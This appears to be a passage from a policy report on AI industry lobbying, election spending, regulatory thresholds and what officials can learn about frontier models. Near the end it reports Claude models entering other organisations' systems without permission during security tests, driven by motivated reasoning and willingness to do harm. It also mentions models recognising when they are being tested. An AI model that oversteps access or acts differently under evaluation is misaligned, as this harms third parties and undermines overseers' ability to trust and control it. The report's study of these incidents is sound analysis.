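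Parts of this programme fit the staffer's description. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release and use third-party testers, and he doubts that risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. But other parts would restrict Anthropic considerably. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists a government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

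Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company looking for a low-cost way to keep rivals out would be unlikely to ask for either. Its allies have not behaved like a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists either. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cool reception outside Anthropic, and the safety advocates quoted by Common Dreams say the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

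Anthropic's voluntary measures are weaker evidence of its intentions. It says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic also listed the delay as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone will decide when it ends.

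The clearest requests for protection from competitors concern China. OpenAI's 2025 filing called for restrictions on Chinese models, and Anthropic has long wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. Both measures have security arguments behind them, but both would also hold back commercial rivals. Nvidia opposes limits on chip exports because it would lose customers. There is little evidence that developers have sought barriers against American start-ups. For most of the companies, the record fits the accusation that they want weak rules much better than the accusation that they want rules to keep rivals out.

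### Do the thresholds spare small firms?

A rule can protect incumbents even if they never asked for it. The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is meant to prevent this. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties, so the common concern that safety paperwork will overwhelm small companies does not apply to this law.

The burden is heavier on a firm that has just crossed the regulatory threshold. Suppose that reports, audits and compliance staff cost any covered developer $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.015 per cent for Anthropic at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate. The medium-sized challenger would spend a share of its revenue more than a hundred times larger, and it is also the company most likely to threaten the leaders.

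Thresholds based on computing power have a different weakness. Ball warns that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will cover far more models in a few years, including those of firms that cannot afford to comply. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, assuming an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. If the price of computing halved every two years, reaching it would cost about $17 million after six years. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act has no revenue test, so it would eventually cover some fairly small companies, though its duties are light.

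Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build a more capable model with fewer operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). One of the richest developers can therefore release highly capable models below the threshold, while a less efficient newcomer could exceed it with a worse model. Such laws still regulate Anthropic as a company if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but duties that attach to each frontier model would not apply to its other models. Ball's proposal to regulate companies instead of models would avoid much of this problem.

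### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best-known evidence that technology rules favour large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies that were more and less exposed to the law, across 61 countries. In a 2022 working paper they estimated that it cut exposed companies' profits by 8 per cent and their sales by 2 per cent. The percentage fall in profits was almost twice the average at small technology companies, while the law hardly affected large ones.

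Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the narrower market for advertising, visitor statistics and other tools that outside firms supply to websites. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the more than 27,000 websites they examined used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

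The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, however small. American frontier laws exempt small developers from most duties, so we can infer little about those laws from Frey and Presidente's GDPR estimate. The estimate is more relevant to the EU's AI Act and to laws like Colorado's, which are not limited to large developers.

Johnson and colleagues' result may apply even to AI rules that exempt small developers, because the websites themselves chose to drop small suppliers. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with an audited safety report, and an exempt start-up without one would then lose the sale. The start-up could pay for an audit voluntarily, but the exemption would then save it little. No one has yet measured whether this happens with AI.

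### Capture by the professions

Groups outside the AI industry also have a reason to seek barriers. Ball expects AI to threaten lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. If Congress created one regulator for all advanced AI, each of these groups could lobby it to slow AI down or make it less useful. A profession might ask that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with its members' work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example.

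Capture of this kind would produce too much regulation and harm AI companies, among others. It is plausible, because professions have long used licensing to exclude competitors, as Stigler found. But professions do not need a central regulator to keep AI out. In 2025 the Illinois legislature banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers. Ball thinks legislatures are the right place for such disputes, because voters can at least see the trade-off there. His objection is also weaker against an agency that may act only on catastrophic risk, because that agency would have no authority over who gives legal advice.

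### A proposed limit on capability

On the day Amodei published his programme, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier.

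Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. (In practice models predict fragments of words.)

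Such a limit would not obviously favour OpenAI. Unlike a compliance cost, a limit on capability costs nothing to a start-up far below it. The leaders reach it first, and followers can catch up while the leaders wait. But followers learn from the leaders' models, so they might catch up less than one would expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely.

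OpenAI would still gain from common limits. It paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common limits would reduce that disadvantage by restricting its rivals too, and might also improve safety. An agreement among competitors not to outdo one another could also save them a great deal of money, as a cartel does. Companies outside a voluntary agreement could overtake its members, who would then have a strong reason to ask governments to impose the limit on everybody.

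The choice of measure is where self-interest could most easily hide. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own loss figures and welcoming the idea of shared measures. His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a capability index from Epoch AI:

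| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. It would also have left OpenAI free to use the method behind the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic could have benefited in the same way, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140. The advantage to OpenAI is therefore less suspicious than it looks. OpenAI had also suggested using perplexity alongside other tests, so Kaplan's objection applies fully only to a rule that uses perplexity alone.

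Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also had a drawback for OpenAI, since they give competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Kaplan's alternatives deserve the same suspicion. He prefers tests of finished models, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. Anthropic already has outside evaluators and a delay, so a mild version of these rules would require little change from it. He also reports that Anthropic's larger models score better on an automated measure of misalignment. This finding suits Anthropic because it is about to pretrain another larger model, though Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

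Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that under Amodei's programme incumbents would write the rules and then keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. His objection also applies to one part of OpenAI's plan. A newcomer could reach the limit without any paperwork, but to go further it would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, and the proof might cost a company with one model as much as a company with twenty. The height of that barrier depends on what counts as proof and who judges it. OpenAI's proposal does not specify either, or the number at which the first limit would apply. If that number were just above OpenAI's best model and just below a rival's next one, OpenAI would find it hard to answer the accusation of self-interest.

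## How much do AI companies spend on politics, and who opposes them?

American law requires companies to disclose only some of their political spending. AI companies and their investors can influence the federal government in six main ways.

| Channel | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Each quarter's total, the subjects, the lobbyists' names and the agencies they contacted | How much went on each subject, and what the lobbyists asked for |
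| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying total | Which member wanted what |
| Super PACs | Donors' names, and spending for or against each candidate | The people behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit |
| Nonprofits | Yearly income and spending, published late | Most donors |
| Hiring former officials | The past government posts of anyone who registers as a lobbyist | The work of those who advise without registering |
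| Personal access | Large political gifts, and whatever reporters find out | What executives and officials say to each other |

### Lobbying

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. In all of 2023, OpenAI spent about $260,000 and Anthropic about $280,000, according to the website PowerMap (2026). Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024.

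The three filings add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million. The news site Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. The tax code counts attempts to influence state legislatures and the general public, which the lobbying law leaves out, but it covers fewer officials in the executive branch. So it is unclear whether Nvidia or Anthropic did more lobbying in Washington.

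Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). It had spent $5.8 million in the same months a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so the recent growth has come mainly from the newcomers. Google usually reports a little over $3 million a quarter, but Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, for April to June. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, taxes and children's safety, and their filings do not divide the total by subject, so outsiders do not know how much of it concerned AI.

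Lobbying filings show which subjects and bills a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed a bill. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on export controls and on a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information.

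These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it earned in the quarter. If lobbying reliably produced the policies a company wanted, Anthropic would presumably spend much more on it.

The number of lobbyists may be a better measure of the industry's reach than the money it spends. Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). That was 26 per cent of all registered lobbyists, and 168 per cent more than in 2022. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or business associations. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. An association like the Chamber can also oppose a popular bill on behalf of a member that does not want to do so in its own name. Groups that work on AI risk or civil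 rights typically spend in the low six figures a year, according to Truthout.

### Former officials and personal access

Companies also pay for people who know how government works. Bloomberg Government reports that Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, works at a law firm that lobbies for OpenAI. Legis1 reports that Nvidia hired an aide to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a leading advocate of stricter antitrust rules for technology companies. Such a hire shows what a company is worried about, but it is weak evidence that the company got the policy it wanted.

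An executive who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for the company does not have to register as a lobbyist, so a dinner with the president does not have to appear in any filing. Issue One, which campaigns for limits on the industry's influence, lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen as members of a White House advisory council on AI. It also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026.

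Large gifts often come before this kind of access. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026).

Good relations with the White House may matter more than lobbying spending. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI on federal lobbying in each of the first three quarters of 2026, yet the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models in June.

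### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network favouring light regulation, began in August 2025. Its main donors are the Brockmans, who gave $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It wants one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. One arm supports Democrats and another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI can run advertisements without naming its donors. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, though the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

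The AI network copies the strategy of Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent some of it against politicians who wanted stricter rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. The AI network's advertisements, like Fairshake's, seldom mention the industry that pays for them, and focus instead on jobs, immigration or loyalty to Trump.

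Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First. It wants developers to disclose more about their models, supports limits on chip exports and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic does not allow the nonprofit to spend the company's donations on elections, but those donations can pay for its other work and leave more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

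Meta set up its own committees for elections in the states, which have produced most of the binding American AI rules. It announced $20 million for one in California and $45 million for another working across the states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Both figures are planned spending, and the actual amounts may have been lower. In June 2026 another super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, began campaigning against candidates the AI industry supported.

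Super PACs must report whom they pay, but Leading the Future's reports show little about where the money ended up. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the network's two candidate arms had sent more than 90 per cent of their spending through newly created Delaware companies (Birnbaum, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Those companies may then have paid pollsters and advertisers whose names are not disclosed. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC has had too few members to rule on the complaint (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

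### How much the groups spent

Published totals for the two networks range from about $37 million to $117 million, because they cover different periods and count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from FEC records that the networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. By 26 October, with a week to go, they had spent another $8.5 million on the general election, which brings the total for congressional races in the filings to about $59 million.

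Bloomberg's count after the election, which NDTV Profit published, is about twice as high.

| Spender | Main aim | Spending in the 2026 elections | Congressional candidates backed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national framework for AI | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | Stricter AI rules | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Fairshake | Lighter rules for cryptocurrency | $166 million | – | – |
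| Elon Musk | Mainly Republican candidates | More than $445 million | – | – |

One more week of campaigning probably cannot explain the whole difference. Some of it is spending that did not go toward congressional candidates, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Public First's total needs the most caution because it is the group's own figure. The filings suggest that it spent about $23 million on congressional primaries and only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October.

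Fundraising claims need the same caution. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the FEC. The larger figure covers the whole network and may include pledges, which are not always paid. Brockman, for example, later withdrew from a second donation of $25 million.

Fairshake alone spent more than both AI networks together, even by the higher count. Musk spent $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two networks. His company xAI trains frontier models, but he supported Republicans generally and has many other interests, so calling his spending AI money would be misleading. He gained very little from it in Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he spent about $224 million there and that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

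### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. In 2025 he joined a crowded Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of retiring congressman Jerrold Nadler. That November, Leading the Future named him as its first target. Bores was not close to leading the race, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him by letting him campaign as the man the AI industry feared.

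The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, gives these figures, which agree with Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the race. (Bloomberg's figure for Public First is $15 million.)

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 per cent of the votes counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1 per cent, Bores had 35 per cent and Jack Schlossberg had 11 per cent.

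Leading the Future got the result it wanted while spending less than its opponent, Public First. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also helped by endorsing Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million supporting him. Including that money, outside groups spent about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, compared with Public First's $13 million. Bores came within four points of winning. Leading the Future's attack may have cost him the race, or it may have helped an obscure candidate get that close.

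Beating Bores could not change the RAISE Act, because Hochul had signed the weaker version six months before the primary. The attack makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the aim was to "intimidate" politicians into keeping quiet about AI safety. A legislator who drops an AI bill for that reason leaves no record, so the warning could work without anyone being able to measure its effect.

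The victory also lost the network some donor support. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew his planned second donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Leading the Future then largely stayed out of close contests. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

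### The Senate race in South Carolina

The largest exception was South Carolina. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, died on 11 July 2026, and his sister Darline Graham took over his seat. With Trump's support, she won a special primary in August against nine other candidates. In September, Leading the Future included her in a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates in four conservative states, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The seat looked safe because Trump had carried the state by 18 percentage points in 2024, which may be why the network chose her.

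It spent more as the polls tightened. Its Republican arm, American Mission, and a closely linked new super PAC, Building the Future, together spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Bloomberg's lower figure of $4.1 million may leave out some of the new group's spending. CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* reports that the main Republican super PAC for Senate races put in another $5 million. Graham still lost by about four points to Annie Andrews, a paediatrician, who became the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in South Carolina since 1998.

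Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but it is weak evidence for that. Graham's nomination had split her party. *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026) reports that supporters of Ralph Norman, the congressman she beat in the runoff, urged Republicans to write in his name, and that Norman's son endorsed Andrews. Andrews campaigned mainly on the cost of healthcare and petrol, though she also wanted stronger protections for children online. In WFAE's *Annie Andrews' surprise Senate win shakes up SC politics* (2026), local reporter Maayan Schechter credited a well-funded campaign in a very good year for Democrats, and did not mention AI. The race does show that nearly $5 million from AI groups was not enough to elect a Republican in a state Trump had won easily.

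### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, or 85 per cent, with two still undecided at the time of the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59 per cent. These win rates reflect which races each group entered more than what its money achieved.

Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. A group that gives money to 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and to eight who each have an even chance should expect about 43 victories even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. Besides Graham, Republicans it supported lost competitive House races in North Carolina and Montana.

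Spending on a safe seat can still matter if it comes before the primary, which often decides who holds the seat for years. Fewer people vote in primaries, and many of them know little about the candidates, so advertising probably has more effect. In Montana, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on advertisements supporting Aaron Flint in a Republican primary, and he beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and advertising alone seldom explains so large a margin. Flint then lost the general election in November, after the Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him.

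Public First backed candidates in some harder races. One of its committees spent over $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary. Its successful candidates also include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Its record also partly reflects the national swing, since several of the Republicans it supported lost.

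Candidates do not always take the positions their donors want. Leading the Future spent $2 million in Florida supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

### Other organised opponents

Residents who oppose data centres have won a great deal with little national money. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centre construction. Olson's theory helps explain this, since a data centre may bring noise and higher electricity bills to a small group of neighbours. These victories affect where companies build and may slow them down, but they do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

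Copyright holders, such as musicians and publishers, are another small group with a lot to lose. They want developers to pay them for training models on their work, but paying them would not necessarily make the models safer.

Unions have millions of members and large political budgets, and the AFL-CIO opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. But unions' political spending also covers wages, healthcare and many other issues, and their election spending totals do not show how much concerned AI.

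State attorneys general have no campaign fund for this purpose, but they can sue. They also have a reason to oppose preemption, because it could take away laws they enforce. Democrats won five more of these offices in November, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues.

Some nonprofits try to make industry money a liability for the candidates who receive it. Common Dreams reports that Demand Progress, a progressive group, runs a website called AI Money Watch that tracks Leading the Future's spending. The Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. It also commissioned a poll in which about three-quarters of likely voters in three states said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. The poll may overstate the effect,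 because people often exaggerate how they would react to a single fact and the group had an interest in the answer.

Most of these opponents want to keep state laws in force, so they can work together against preemption. Agreeing on a federal law would be much harder. A union might accept weak rules on model testing in return for protection against layoffs, but that would be a bad trade for someone worried about catastrophe.

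### Who pays for the campaign for regulation?

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spend money on elections. Public First says it spent more than Leading the Future did, and election filings show that it did so in the Bores race. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which may be nearly true of lobbying but is wrong about elections.

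But Public First depends heavily on one AI company, Anthropic. HR NEWS describes the contest as one part of the industry against another, with commercial interests on both sides. Anthropic may gain customers and recruits from its reputation for safety, and it already does much of what it wants the law to require. Public First also takes money from donors it does not name, even though it asks companies to be more open. It might hesitate to support a rule that its largest donor disliked, such as a long pause in training.

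Public First's supporters can answer that the source of the money does not make the policy bad. Most Americans want more regulation, but free-riding makes it hard for them to fund a campaign, so one on this scale almost has to depend on a few large donors. Half of the nonprofit's money also came from donors other than Anthropic. Still, the group would lose a large part of its budget if Anthropic withdrew its support.

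Some safety advocates have attacked Anthropic. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping in February its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers included Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist. The centre counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

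The statement is good evidence that Anthropic does not control the wider campaign for AI safety. However, its signers have different aims. They include safety researchers but also accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and might sign to embarrass a company that asks for regulation. The statement also provides little evidence about whether a group that relies on Anthropic's money would criticise the company as openly.

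### Has the money bought results?

Federal preemption is the clearest test so far of whether political spending gets AI companies the laws they want. The companies that favor preemption hired more lobbyists and their allies built a large election fund, but Congress has not passed a ceiling on state AI laws. Opponents with much smaller lobbying budgets stopped it. This fits Baumgartner's finding that resources only weakly predict who wins.

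Money has probably been more useful for preventing new laws. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 senators, so a group could block a bill by keeping just a few Republicans from supporting it. But Congress fails to act on most subjects and might well have failed to act on this one without any lobbying, so the lack of a strong federal law cannot be credited to the industry's money alone.

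Votes in the new Congress will provide better evidence. Leading the Future supported dozens of its members, in both parties. If they vote for a ceiling on state laws much more often than unsupported colleagues from similar districts, that would suggest either that the money changed votes or that the network chose politicians who already agreed with it. Statements they made before receiving support would help show which. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, now says that federal law must preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", but he may have held that view before he received the support.

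## Where do officials get their information about frontier AI?

A senator who has never taken money from the AI industry still needs to learn what the newest models can do before voting on a bill about them. The companies that built the models hold most of the evidence, and they gain influence when officials cannot check their claims. Callander and Li model an extreme case in which the regulator learns about a new product only from the firms' recommendations.

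### What only the developers know

Developers seldom publish how they train their models, so legislators can lack relevant facts even when nobody has lied to them. Until Anthropic disclosed it in December 2026, for example, legislators had no easy way to see that most of that year's Claude models fell below the computing threshold in state laws.

Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, and never release others. In mid-July 2026, for example, nobody outside Anthropic could use its most capable model. Outsiders may therefore misjudge how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential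 RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Specialists were surprised too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the pace has doubled, the progress a legislature expects over four years would take only two, leaving it half as long to write a rule.

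Sometimes even an AI company does not know what its models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic announced three in July, after an automated search of about 141,000 records of model activity. The search had missed some records, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering files to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

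Officials usually get their first explanation of an incident from the company that reports it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents involving its models were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, which had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet, and not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the letter, which Anthropic had by then walked back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The misconfiguration was real, but a legislator who read only the letter might have concluded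 that companies should set up their tests more carefully, and asked nothing about the models.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts came mostly from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, though one was a congressional staffer and another had been one. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

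| Channel | Interviews | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain risks and offer their own safety policies as the pattern for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Money, computing power and jobs for researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold important facts and publicise favourable examples |
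| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to "builders" |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for candidates, and favours such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can read |

The former staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this with debating the military over its own statistics. The company has better numbers and can always produce more, so its critics lose the argument even when they are right about the policy. Another expert thought that voluntary measures, such as the safety policy Anthropic published in 2023, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Anthropic has since given Congress a draft bill. Mowshowitz described the bill as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state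 law.

On information management, the experts said that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies disclose little about their training data. One also described slow or incomplete answers to officials' questions.

The counts measure which channels the experts recognised, not how much each one changed policy. A list of suspicious practices may also prompt people to find examples of them. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they set out to study harmful influence, so they left out cases where a company's advice improved a rule. Company staff might have given better reasons for withholding information, such as keeping it from criminals.

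Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured, but in early 2024 there was little policy to capture. No government they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models. None of them suggested that companies were trying to change who regulates them, but since 2025 the industry's biggest request has been preemption, which would do that. Only four experts considered donations an important channel, and that was before the two AI super PAC networks existed. But California now requires developers to publish safety frameworks, the EU can fine them, and at least one developer has let outsiders examine its internal data. So companies now try harder to influence policy, but officials also know more about them than in 2024. The interviews are too old to show which change matters more.

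### Research that companies pay for

Officials who distrust a company can consult academics instead, but academics may depend on the company too. Experiments on the largest models need more computing power than most universities can afford, so academics often work with a developer and study questions that interest the developer. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study recalled asking a group of scholars at a conference on fairness and accountability how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had, although all of them were very critical of corporate influence.

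Funding can change the balance of published research even if all researchers keep their views and write what they believe. Suppose 100 researchers publish two papers a year each, and half of them think a certain risk is serious. A company then pays for 20 of the doubters to teach less, and each of them publishes four papers a year instead of two. The doubters now publish 140 papers a year, and the researchers who think the risk is serious publish 100. The former congressional staffer described companies doing something like this by supporting people who already agreed with them. Companies can also offer seats on advisory boards or endow professorships. Some experts thought that think tanks faced similar pressures.

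Companies have also paid for technical staff in congressional offices. The former staffer thought that this expertise makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The reason may be capture, or that someone in the office understands the technology.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) extends the concern to safety research. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might design a test for dangerous abilities, show that its models pass, and persuade officials that the test makes a law unnecessary. The developer would then control both the standard and the result. The White House accord fits this argument fairly well, since the companies helped write it and it has no penalties.

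But voluntary standards can also make later laws easier to write. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them, and the legislature would have found it harder to require them if none had existed. Some company research also weakens the company's own case, such as Anthropic's account of faults in its models. Yew and Judge's concern is therefore strongest where a company offers a standard as a substitute for a binding rule and outsiders cannot repeat the company's tests.

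### What companies put in writing

Critics of industry influence fear that well-resourced participants will submit so much technical material in public comments on proposed rules that they gain an advantage over everybody else. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in AI policy in a November 2026 study.

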